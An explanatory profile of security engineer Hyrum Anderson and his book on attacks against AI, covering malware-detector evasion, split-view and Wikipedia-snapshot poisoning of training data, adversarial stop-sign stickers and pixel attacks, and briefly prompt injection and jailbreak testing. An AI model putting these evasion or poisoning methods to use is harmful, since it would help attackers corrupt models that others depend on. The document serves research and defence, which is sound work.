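# Hyrum Anderson at Robust Intelligence and the book Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker

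## Who is Hyrum Anderson, and what did he do before Robust Intelligence?

Hyrum Anderson is an engineer who works on the security of machine learning systems, programs that learn from examples how to sort, score or generate things. His field, adversarial machine learning, studies how people can deliberately make these systems fail and how to defend them. He spent about a decade at American defence laboratories and computer security companies, and from about 2020 to 2022 he helped lead the Microsoft group that attacks the company's own AI. He then moved to the start-up Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in 2024. He and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a Microsoft colleague, wrote a book for general readers about attacks on AI, which Wiley published in 2023.

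Anderson came to security from machine learning. He studied electrical engineering at Brigham Young University and the University of Washington, and his doctorate leaned towards signal processing and machine learning, according to Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson*. On a Microsoft podcast, Security Unlocked's *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), he called himself a relative newcomer to security, an engineer and researcher who had applied his craft to it. He was drawn to the field by its purpose. He had worked on defence projects at the national laboratories (his biographies list MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia), and he said he had looked for the same sense of mission in every job since.

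The Org's *Hyrum Anderson* lists him at Sandia from 2010 and at Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins, from 2014. Anderson remembers a colleague telling him that Mandiant had hired data scientists without a clear idea of what they would do. He considers the many failed attempts of that period useful. In 2015 he joined Endgame, a security software company that Elastic later bought, and became its chief scientist. There he began the work he became known for, studying what attackers could do if they knew that an antivirus product relied on machine learning.

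### How to fool a malware detector

An antivirus product has to decide whether a file is safe, ideally before it runs. A machine learning classifier does this by measuring features of the file, such as its size, the Windows functions it calls and how random its bytes look, and turning them into a score. The product blocks any file that scores above a threshold. This can catch malware that nobody has seen before, which a list of known bad files cannot. But the features are only correlated with malice, so an attacker can change them while keeping the file malicious.

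That is an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters the input until the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. With images, the alteration has to be too small for a person to notice. The constraint on malware is harder to meet because the file must still run and do its damage.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, put the attacker's aim in symbols. Write p(malicious | x) for the true probability that a file x is malicious, p̂ for the model's estimate of it, and η for the threshold. The attacker wants a changed file x\* for which

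p(malicious | x\*) > η but p̂(malicious | x\*) < η.

Better training narrows the gap between p and p̂, but attackers would have a second way to evade detection even if the model were perfect. Nearly all the files on a customer's computer are harmless, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms for every million clean files. Vendors therefore set η high, and a file that is more likely malicious than not can still score below it and go undetected.

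Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants bad data in the training set, such as malicious files labeled "clean", so that the model trained on it misbehaves later. An owner who discovers this may have to discard the model and train another, as Siva Kumar said on another podcast, Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023).

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. Someone with access to its internals can calculate which change to the input will increase its error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers. Anderson's best-known experiment used the kind of black-box attack that gives the attacker the least information, where the service returns only a verdict of malicious or benign, with no score to show whether the last change helped.

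### The evasion study and the EMBER dataset

Anderson first presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, and the fuller paper followed in January 2018. He and his colleagues trained a classifier on 100,000 Windows programs to serve as the target. At the threshold they used, it caught about 90% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The attacker was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. It modified a malicious file by choosing from a fixed menu of changes, each of which should have left the program working. The agent earned 10 points if the classifier labeled the modified file benign, and nothing otherwise. It could make up to ten changes per file and 50,000 in total during training.

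The team trained four agents on four collections of malware, then tested each on 200 files that were not in its training data. For comparison, they also made random changes.

| Malware collection | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

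The trained agent barely beat blind luck. With some 200 files to a row, one percentage point is about two files. So the experiment is poor evidence that machine learning makes a good attacker, and much better evidence that the classifier was brittle, since nearly any tampering got a tenth to a quarter of the files past it. Commercial scanners seemed to share the weakness. The team uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past dozens of antivirus engines, and for ransomware the median number of engines raising an alarm fell from 52.5 out of 65 to 16.5. Random changes did about as well there too. (The engines on VirusTotal are only part of what the vendors sell, as the paper points out.)

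To test whether a defender could learn from the attack, the team added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the training data and retrained the classifier. The agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. Anderson and his colleagues acknowledged that this was weak evidence. The software they used to edit the files left traces, so the retrained model may have learned to detect the editing software instead of the malware. They warned that a defender could in effect poison their own dataset this way. When they ran ten of the evasive files from the mixed collection, only eight still worked, so some of the counted evasions were broken, harmless programs.

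Others later achieved much higher evasion rates with the same general idea. *MERLIN* (2022) reports rates of up to 74.2% against one research classifier and 70% against a commercial antivirus product. These figures are not directly comparable with the modest rates of 2018 because the targets and training methods differ, but they suggest that the earlier rates were not the most the approach could achieve.

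The research classifier in that later study came from Anderson's other project at Endgame. Large public datasets had helped image recognition advance, but malware research had no equivalent. Copyright law stops researchers from sharing ordinary commercial programs, expert labeling takes time, and few people want to distribute a large collection of live malware. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides measurements of 1.1 million Windows files instead of the files themselves, with a digital fingerprint for each so that researchers can match it to the original. The training set covers 900,000 files, divided equally among malicious, benign and unlabeled. The test set covers another 200,000, half of them malicious. All the test files date from the last two months of 2017, later than the training files, so a model is tested on malware newer than its training data, as a real product would be.

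Anderson and Roth also supplied a simple baseline model. It used an off-the-shelf method, gradient-boosted decision trees, at default settings. It caught about 93% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1% and took three hours to train once the data were ready. MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, took ten days to train and caught 92.2%. These rates make both models look better than they are. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as benign only if none had, so the disputed files flagged by 1 to 40 vendors were left out. Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively "easy".

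Even so, researchers still use EMBER. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) treats it as a standard benchmark and uses a classifier trained on its 2018 edition. EMBER also has a successor, *EMBER2024* (2025).

Alongside his research, Anderson co-founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). According to The Org, he has sat on its board since August 2017. He also helped to run the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, in which entrants practise attacking and defending models. Microsoft hosted it, and the number of participants doubled in 2021. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used the competition as a case study of how much time and expertise go into an attack that needs few queries.

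### Microsoft

Siva Kumar had been pushing for AI security work inside Microsoft for several years when he recruited Anderson around the turn of 2020. Anderson became principal architect of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business), which he described as a start-up inside the company. He led the group's AI red team, which attacked Microsoft's own AI systems to find failures before others did, and its work turning the lessons into defensive tools.

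The red team would ask the people who had built a system what their worst nightmare was, and then try to make it happen. MITRE's *Included Microsoft*, a revision to a public set of case studies, describes one such exercise against an internal Azure service. The attackers used a valid account to find the model file and the training data, which let them prepare adversarial examples offline that they could then replay against the live service to disrupt it. The machine learning part of the attack depended on an ordinary failure to restrict access to files. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, likewise concluded from a Microsoft engagement that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for a machine learning system.

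The group's best-known product was Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open-source software in May 2021. Will Pearce, who led the red team's operations, built it. He explained on Security Unlocked's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* that he had been writing a new script for every attack and could not keep up. Academics had published many attack algorithms, but in separate code libraries, most of which handled only one or two kinds of data. Counterfit let testers run these attacks from a single command-line program. A tester connected it to a model and either chose an attack or let the program run through many. The program then sent the model altered inputs and logged them along with the model's answers. After a repair, the tester could run the same scan again to check whether the repair had worked. Pearce acknowledged that Counterfit did not protect anything by itself.

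By December 2021 Microsoft had extended Counterfit from evasion to attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. MITRE, the American non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, later connected Counterfit to its own attack-simulation platform. Counterfit may not have stayed useful to Microsoft for long, though. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that when the red team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, the tools and procedures it had built stopped working and the team had to start again.

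Microsoft justified all this with a survey that Anderson did not write. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (at the smaller ones, sometimes the same person). The headline result, which Microsoft repeated for years, is that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the detailed results, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked these tools, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The headline figure seems to count those three as lacking the tools too. The difference matters little, since both fractions are almost 90%.

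The sample matters more, because it left out start-ups, drew mostly on the United States and Europe, and included ten cybersecurity companies, which one would expect to be better prepared than most. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, which much of the research, including Anderson's, has focused on. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) modelled a new round of interviews on the survey.

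Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years. Anderson, one of the company's own specialists, sounded calmer. He told Security Unlocked in 2021 that the risk was everywhere but the threat existed only in niches such as fraud and content moderation, where people got past models by guessing, often without knowing that a model was there. He said nobody had seen much use of sophisticated attack algorithms outside laboratories, because easier methods worked. He expected attackers to turn to these algorithms once better security stopped guessing from working, but would not say whether that would take one year or five.

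### Who founded the red team?

Biographies conflict on who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team. According to Cisco's staff page *Hyrum Anderson*, Anderson founded the team and chaired its governing board. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where Siva Kumar is an affiliate, names Siva Kumar as the founder. Siva Kumar has also written that he founded it, in 2018, and Ray credited him in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, published on Microsoft's news site in 2024.

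Anderson's other biographies give him a smaller role than Cisco's does. Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts* calls him "a founding member", and Robust Intelligence's *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, an announcement from his employer at the time, says that he led the team. The author notes to Siva Kumar and Anderson's book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023), which both men presumably approved, use "founded" for Siva Kumar and "led" for Anderson. Anderson himself said in 2021 that Siva Kumar had led the effort and that he had joined to help co-lead it. In October 2023, when both men appeared on Afternoon Cyber Tea, Anderson again spoke of joining Siva Kumar in work already under way.

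The dates also count against Cisco's account. Anderson was still at Endgame in 2018, so he cannot have founded Microsoft's AI red team if it began that year. But the 2018 date is uncertain. On the same podcast, Siva Kumar recalled putting the team together and selling the idea to colleagues in 2019. In February 2020, he and colleagues wrote that Facebook had been the first company to start an AI red team and that the practice was unexplored elsewhere, which would be odd for Microsoft staff to write if their own company had had a working team for two years.

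The red team probably had a founder and a plan before it had many members. Anderson recalls that in the first engagement after he arrived, he "was the red team", the only machine learning person working with Azure's conventional hackers, who found the models for him to break. The record supports Siva Kumar as the founder and Anderson as the person who did much of the early technical work and then led the group, so Cisco overstates Anderson's role when it says he "founded" it.

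## What did Anderson do at Robust Intelligence, and what became of that work at Cisco?

In 2022 Anderson left Microsoft for Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected other companies' AI models. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, and Kojin Oshiba, his former student, had founded it in 2019. Before a customer released a model, the company's software ran hundreds of automated tests on it and its data, according to Robust Intelligence's *New Capabilities to Stay Ahead of AI Risk* (2023). After release, software called an AI firewall checked the model's inputs and outputs and blocked those it classified as unsafe. The firewall used the test results and "learns from a specific model's weaknesses", according to Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*. If the tests showed, say, that a pricing model gave absurd answers whenever one field was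 empty, the firewall could block requests that left that field empty.

The firewall is older than Anderson's time at the company. According to Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Robust Intelligence first sold it in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, when it existed only as a mock-up in a design program. Seven of the twelve employees quit before the delivery date, and the remaining five shipped it on time. This early version protected predictive models, such as one that estimates whether a traveller will book a room. In early 2023, as attention turned to ChatGPT, customers stopped committing money to that kind of protection. Singer gave Oshiba two engineers and six weeks to build a prototype firewall for generative AI.

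Warner wrote this profile of the two founders for Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor, and does not mention Anderson. Such a profile would probably leave out a senior engineer whatever he had done, so Anderson may still have worked on the new version. But nothing suggests that he invented the firewall or led the rebuild.

Anderson joined as a distinguished engineer, according to The Org. He still had that title on August 9, 2023, when Chickowski quoted him in *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks*. Afternoon Cyber Tea introduced him as chief technology officer (CTO) on October 3, so he probably became CTO in between. The RSA Conference website lists him as CTO beside a talk from April 2023, but someone most likely updated his biography later.

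### Simple tests and limited access

As CTO, Anderson mostly recommended ordinary precautions. He said on the podcast that programmers had long used unit tests, small automatic checks that each part of a program works, but that even mature companies had no such routine for their AI models. Red teams find failures through expertise and persistence, but he thought many simple failures could be caught without either, by what he called "just software checks that have to happen".

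He also urged companies to decide which data an AI system could reach and what it could do automatically, and said these limits could matter as much as preventing a poisoning or evasion attack. In *How do you Navigate AI Security in an Evolving Landscape?* (2023), an interview with the venture capital firm Unusual Ventures, he advised developers to treat a language model as an untrusted human user. If they would not let a stranger read a database, they should not connect it to a model that the stranger can talk to. They should also clean up the model's output before another program acts on it, because a hostile user can influence what the model writes.

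Anderson counted failures with no attacker as part of the same risk. His example was the system that Zillow, an American property company, used to value and buy houses. He thought Zillow had built it well, but the market changed and no longer matched the data it had learned from. The company closed the project in 2021 after losing $304 million.

Anderson had a commercial interest in recommending automated tests, since his company sold them. That interest explains less of his advice to restrict what a model can access, because customers can do that without buying anything, and he had reached much the same conclusion about permissions at Microsoft.

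### Poisoning a dataset for $60

Anderson's research in this period included data poisoning. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter a model's training data and had studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would insert the bad data. Anderson was the sixth of nine authors, five of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Another co-author, Will Pearce, had built Counterfit at Microsoft and had since moved to NVIDIA.

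The weakness lies in how people share very large image datasets. Copyright, privacy and storage costs keep the maintainers from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys an expired name can put any picture at the old address, though they cannot change the caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the downloader gets a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

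The team checked ten datasets. Three contain faces labeled with names, and the other seven pair images with captions. The table shows how much of each dataset sat on expired domains and the minimum an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
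| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, because more of their domains have lapsed. But even COYO-700M, which came out while the team was working, was exposed on the day of its release. Collecting its images had taken nearly a year, and the domains hosting 0.1% of them were already for sale.

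The paper's best-known figure is $60, which would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M that is about 41,000 pictures. To see whether anyone would have received poisoned pictures, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. The team's servers returned only a "not found" error, but the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack, and found none in the two datasets they examined. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

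To test whether so little poison has any effect, the team trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M that they had altered themselves. To make the model label a chosen picture "apple", for example, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains with captions containing the word, and replaced each image with the chosen picture. This worked for six of ten target pictures. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture as obscene, worked for nine of ten. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset. This is strong evidence that the attack can work, though it comes from one model and twenty targets. It doesn't show that $60 is enough, because the attacker needs domains that host pictures with suitable captions, not just the cheapest domains. The team budgeted $1,000 for each of the two sets of targets.

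Their other attack, frontrunning, was aimed at Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but people who train models use official snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays there. Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when the copying would reach a given article:

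t ≈ s + (t′ − s′)

Here s and s′ are the starting times of the new snapshot and the previous one, and t′ is when the previous one reached the article. The predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. About a third of reverted edits survived for more than an hour, which was often long enough to allow for that error. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2%. They edited nothing themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

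Both attacks have fairly simple defences. To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The downloader then recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. Two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already came with hashes, but almost none of the tools for downloading them checked the hashes. Six more datasets added hashes after the team's warning, and the team updated the most popular download tool with an option to check them. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which the team estimated would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections.

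Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, poisoned or not. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional, since many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

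The conference reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it breaks no existing defence and reveals no new kind of flaw. The authors replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, including three that came out after they had published their warning. The reviewers' objection about novelty is fair, but the authors' reply matters more to anyone who has to train a model on such data.

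On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Siva Kumar wrongly said that Anderson and his co-authors had shown that $60 was enough to poison Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. The $60 figure applies to the two image collections. Common Crawl distributes copies of pages rather than a list of addresses, so buying an expired domain does not change what the archive has already saved. Carlini and colleagues describe Common Crawl as harder to defend, because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with or can review every change, but they do not estimate the cost of poisoning it.

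### The AI Risk Database and the NIST taxonomy

Developers also use whole models made by strangers. Anderson co-created the AI Risk Database, a free website where they could look up a public model before using it. He told Chickowski that he wanted it to be "VirusTotal for AI", a reference to the service he had once used to test his altered malware. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) announced it that March with results for over 170,000 models.

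The database covered two dangers. One was that opening a model file could harm the user's computer. Some common formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands when a user opens the file, so the software scanned for suspicious commands. It found dozens of collections containing unsafe or vulnerable components, but every potentially dangerous command the company had traced so far seemed harmless or was there for demonstration or research, some of it the company's own.

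The other danger was that the model might simply work badly. Where the company could find suitable data, it tested models for security, fairness and everyday reliability. It graded them against one another, so a model could score better than most and still be unsafe. Half of the image classifiers failed at least 38% of the tests that made simple changes, such as flipping a picture or altering its contrast, and half failed at least 40% of the deliberate attacks. The company sold such tests, but if its tests were fair, simple changes caused failures almost as often as attacks did, which fits Anderson's view that companies should automate the simple checks first.

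In August 2023 the company and MITRE released the database as open-source software. Researchers at Indiana University added a tool that traced known flaws in the code behind a model (MITRE, 2023). By October 2025 VirusTotal had also moved into the field, and its scan results appeared beside files on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets (VirusTotal, 2025).

Anderson also helped write the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST's record of the January 2024 edition lists him as one of four authors. The taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's aim: to make a system unavailable or less useful, to make it give wrong answers, or to extract private information. The 2024 edition added a section on generative AI with a further aim, abuse, or using the model's own abilities to do harm. It also covered prompt injection,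 in which text slipped into a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text (direct injection) or deliver it through a third party, such as a web page that the model reads (indirect injection).

Robust Intelligence (2024) called the section on generative AI "entirely new". When the next edition appeared in March 2025, Anderson and his colleague Alie Fordyce, writing for Cisco, called the earlier version of that section preliminary. They and their co-authors had expanded it and added an index so that other documents could refer to each attack. NIST's page for the 2025 edition lists six authors, including one each from the British and American government AI institutes. Anderson argued that shared terms help people work together in a fast-moving field.

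### Cisco

Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. Wikipedia's *Draft:Robust Intelligence* cites an August 27 SecurityWeek report of the planned purchase, and Cisco dates the acquisition to October. Warner gives the price as $400 million and says that Singer had three other offers. Cisco calls the start-up foundational to its later security product, AI Defense, and its later research and development group, Foundation AI. The start-up had also researched automated ways to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to break its own rules, and Cisco's products now include this kind of testing.

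Anderson moved to Cisco with the company. Cisco's staff page lists him as Director of Security and AI Engineering, while a page from Splunk, which Cisco owns, lists him as Senior Director of AI and Security. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear which title is more recent.

Much of what Anderson has published at Cisco continues his work on the AI Risk Database. In February 2025 he announced that Cisco's existing security products for computers and email would now block malicious AI files. In August he announced a partnership with Hugging Face on the security of shared models. According to Cisco, Foundation AI's tools can also reject a model because of its licence or country of origin, so they deal with legal risk as well as attacks. In a later post, Anderson and three co-authors announced that Cisco would contribute to AIUC-1, a standard for adopting AI securely that is meant to put Cisco's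 own list of AI risks into practice.

AI Defense, which Cisco introduced in 2025, finds the AI systems a company is using, scans their components, tests them and guards them while they run. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, describe two kinds of test. The standard test checks for thousands of common problems in minutes, including prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, and its report refers to the standards of NIST and others. For the adaptive test, a customer describes a worry in plain language, and the software devises attacks on that system and changes them according to how the system responds. Customers can use the results to build guardrails for that system, much as Robust Intelligence used its test results in the firewall.

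Testing has had to change because customers now run agents, AI systems that use tools and act on their own. Besides giving bad answers, an agent can misuse whatever it is connected to, which is the danger behind Anderson's advice on access. In November 2026 Cisco announced that Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would help plan the adaptive attacks. Customers will not be able to use Mythos freely; they choose a target they have permission to test, and the software keeps a record tied to a named person.

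Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that AI Defense has about 400 to 500 customers. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the product stops. The Mythos feature was still "coming soon" at the time, and only for selected companies.

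## What does Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker argue?

Wiley published the 224-page *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* on May 2, 2023. In it, Siva Kumar and Anderson argue that companies and governments are handing decisions to AI systems that attackers can fool and defenders cannot reliably protect. As the title suggests, an attacker may need only a well-placed sticker to fool a system, without exploiting a software bug. According to the publisher, they drew on hundreds of interviews with researchers, policymakers, business leaders and national security experts. They are donating the proceeds to Black in AI and the Bountiful Children's Foundation.

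The book seems to have begun as Siva Kumar's project. In the acknowledgments, he calls it his "pandemic sourdough" and says working on it with Anderson was the easiest decision he ever made. He told Afternoon Cyber Tea that he wrote the jokey subheadings, and that he and Anderson wanted to reach both security people curious about machine learning and machine learning people who knew nothing about security. Literary Portland's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar & Hyrum Anderson* (2023), a notice for a book event, describes it as a book of anecdotes for a general audience. Anderson said they wrote it before ChatGPT took off, and its best-known examples are image classifiers.

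In the foreword, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that AI matters most because it makes decisions on a scale that people cannot match. He writes that Facebook receives about 600,000 updates a second, so checking each for five seconds would take at least 160,000 moderators. His point about scale holds, but the calculation is wrong, since that many updates would occupy three million people at any moment. He may have meant updates per minute, which would take about 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

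### Misplaced trust and ordinary failures

The argument starts with the people who use AI. Anderson explained on the podcast that developers train a system to do one thing fairly well, and users expect it to do well at things nobody designed it for. In one of the book's examples, people who have learned to rely on a robot for directions in normal conditions keep relying on it when conditions are no longer normal. An attacker can exploit this trust even when the system performs its intended task well, because the user will believe whatever the attacker makes it output.

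Blogger Curtis McHale's notes on the book, which give page numbers, include another example, in which none of 415 AI tools for diagnosing COVID was fit for clinical use. This mistake differs from following the robot because the COVID tools failed at the task their developers had built them for, but either mistake can do harm without an attacker.

In Chapter 2, Siva Kumar and Anderson discuss AI systems that fail on unusual inputs. They use a scene from the cartoon *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, in which a family straps its pug to the front of a car. The enemy robots cannot decide whether they are looking at a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and they break down. Siva Kumar and Anderson call the film's picture of AI "quite realistic", but a real classifier would probably pick one of its labels, perhaps with high confidence, and the program around it would keep running. McHale's notes on the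 introduction mention this danger of AI systems giving confident answers where a mistake could kill people.

Someone can use a pug to confuse a model without understanding how the model works. Causing the next kind of failure takes more skill, because the attacker calculates exactly which change will produce the wrong answer.

### The stop sign

The first chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, opens in a Seattle park, where a researcher named Ivan Evtimov is nervously holding a stop sign and waiting for a car to pass. The stickers on the sign look like graffiti, but Evtimov and his colleagues designed them to make an image classifier read "Stop" as "Speed Limit 45".

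Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, explain how they did it. An attacker who alters a digital image can change every pixel, including the background. Someone attacking a real sign can change only the sign, and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles. The team therefore searched for a single pattern δ that made this sum as small as possible:

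λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

M is a mask that confines the pattern to the area of the stickers. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets how much its size matters. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, the xᵢ are pictures of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to fit each picture. J measures how far the classifier f is from giving y\*, the answer the attacker wants. Averaging J over many pictures favours a pattern that works from many viewpoints.

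To decide where to put the stickers, the team first calculated a pattern that could cover the whole sign, favoring solutions that changed little of it. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was weakest. The team then limited the pattern to those areas, recalculated it, printed it, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

They tested the result on two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs added. The table shows how often each classifier gave the specific wrong answer the team wanted.

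| Classifier | Alteration | Camera standing still | Camera on a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| American signs | Stickers resembling graffiti words | 66.7% | Not reported |
| German signs | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away, so 100% means 15 photographs out of 15. With the abstract stickers, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability between 37% and 79%, and "Stop" was sometimes a close second. For the moving tests, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and used every tenth frame of the video.

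The experiment shows that an altered real object can still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes, which people had reason to doubt. But the team had full access to the classifiers' internals, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the success rate against the American classifier fell to 70%, although the classifier still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. A car's software must first find the sign in the whole scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard programs that do this on the same signs, and both detected them about as well as ordinary ones.

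Siva Kumar and Anderson are not consistent about these limits. In Chapter 2 they correct the popular story that anyone can send self-driving cars through a junction by putting stickers on a sign, noting that the stickers were "specially designed and precisely placed". Yet in Chapter 3, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, they write that the attack fooled "AI systems in autonomous vehicles", although no autonomous vehicle was involved. The press overstated the result in the same way, as when MIT Technology Review described the stickers as fooling vision systems "used in many vehicles". The sign became famous enough to enter the permanent collection of the Science Museum in London.

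### The panda

The book's other famous example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered it so slightly that a person sees no difference. An image classifier labeled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon, a kind of ape, with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

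Simple arithmetic explains how such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier works out a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can move each input by at most ε should raise the inputs that have positive weights and lower those that have negative ones, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by

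ε × m × n

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.001. Changing every input by that amount, each in the direction that raises the score, moves it by 1, which may be enough to change the classifier's answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on one that looks perfect. A photograph contains far more than 1,000 numbers, so an attacker can move the score even further with changes this small.

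Neural networks are not simple weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work, because designers prefer nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. For each pixel, the attacker calculates which direction increases the model's error, then moves every pixel a small step that way:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, J is the model's error and ∇ₓJ is how the error changes with each pixel. The calculation is quick. One network misread 89.4% of the images in a standard set of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were much larger than in the panda picture, but people could still read the digits easily.

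The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear explanation. It also makes it less likely that adversarial examples are rare accidents. Siva Kumar and Anderson extend the point from pictures to audio. McHale's notes mention recordings that sound like static to a person but make a smart speaker buy something or give away private information.

### Poisoned data and failed defences

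Chapter 4 discusses the data that developers use to train models. Workers who label data are often paid by the piece, which rewards speed over accuracy, and McHale reports that MIT researchers found ten leading benchmark datasets riddled with errors. Language models learn from whatever is on the web, including Reddit forums and "vampire novels", a phrase from one of Siva Kumar's subheadings. If developers miss so many careless errors, they will probably miss deliberate ones too.

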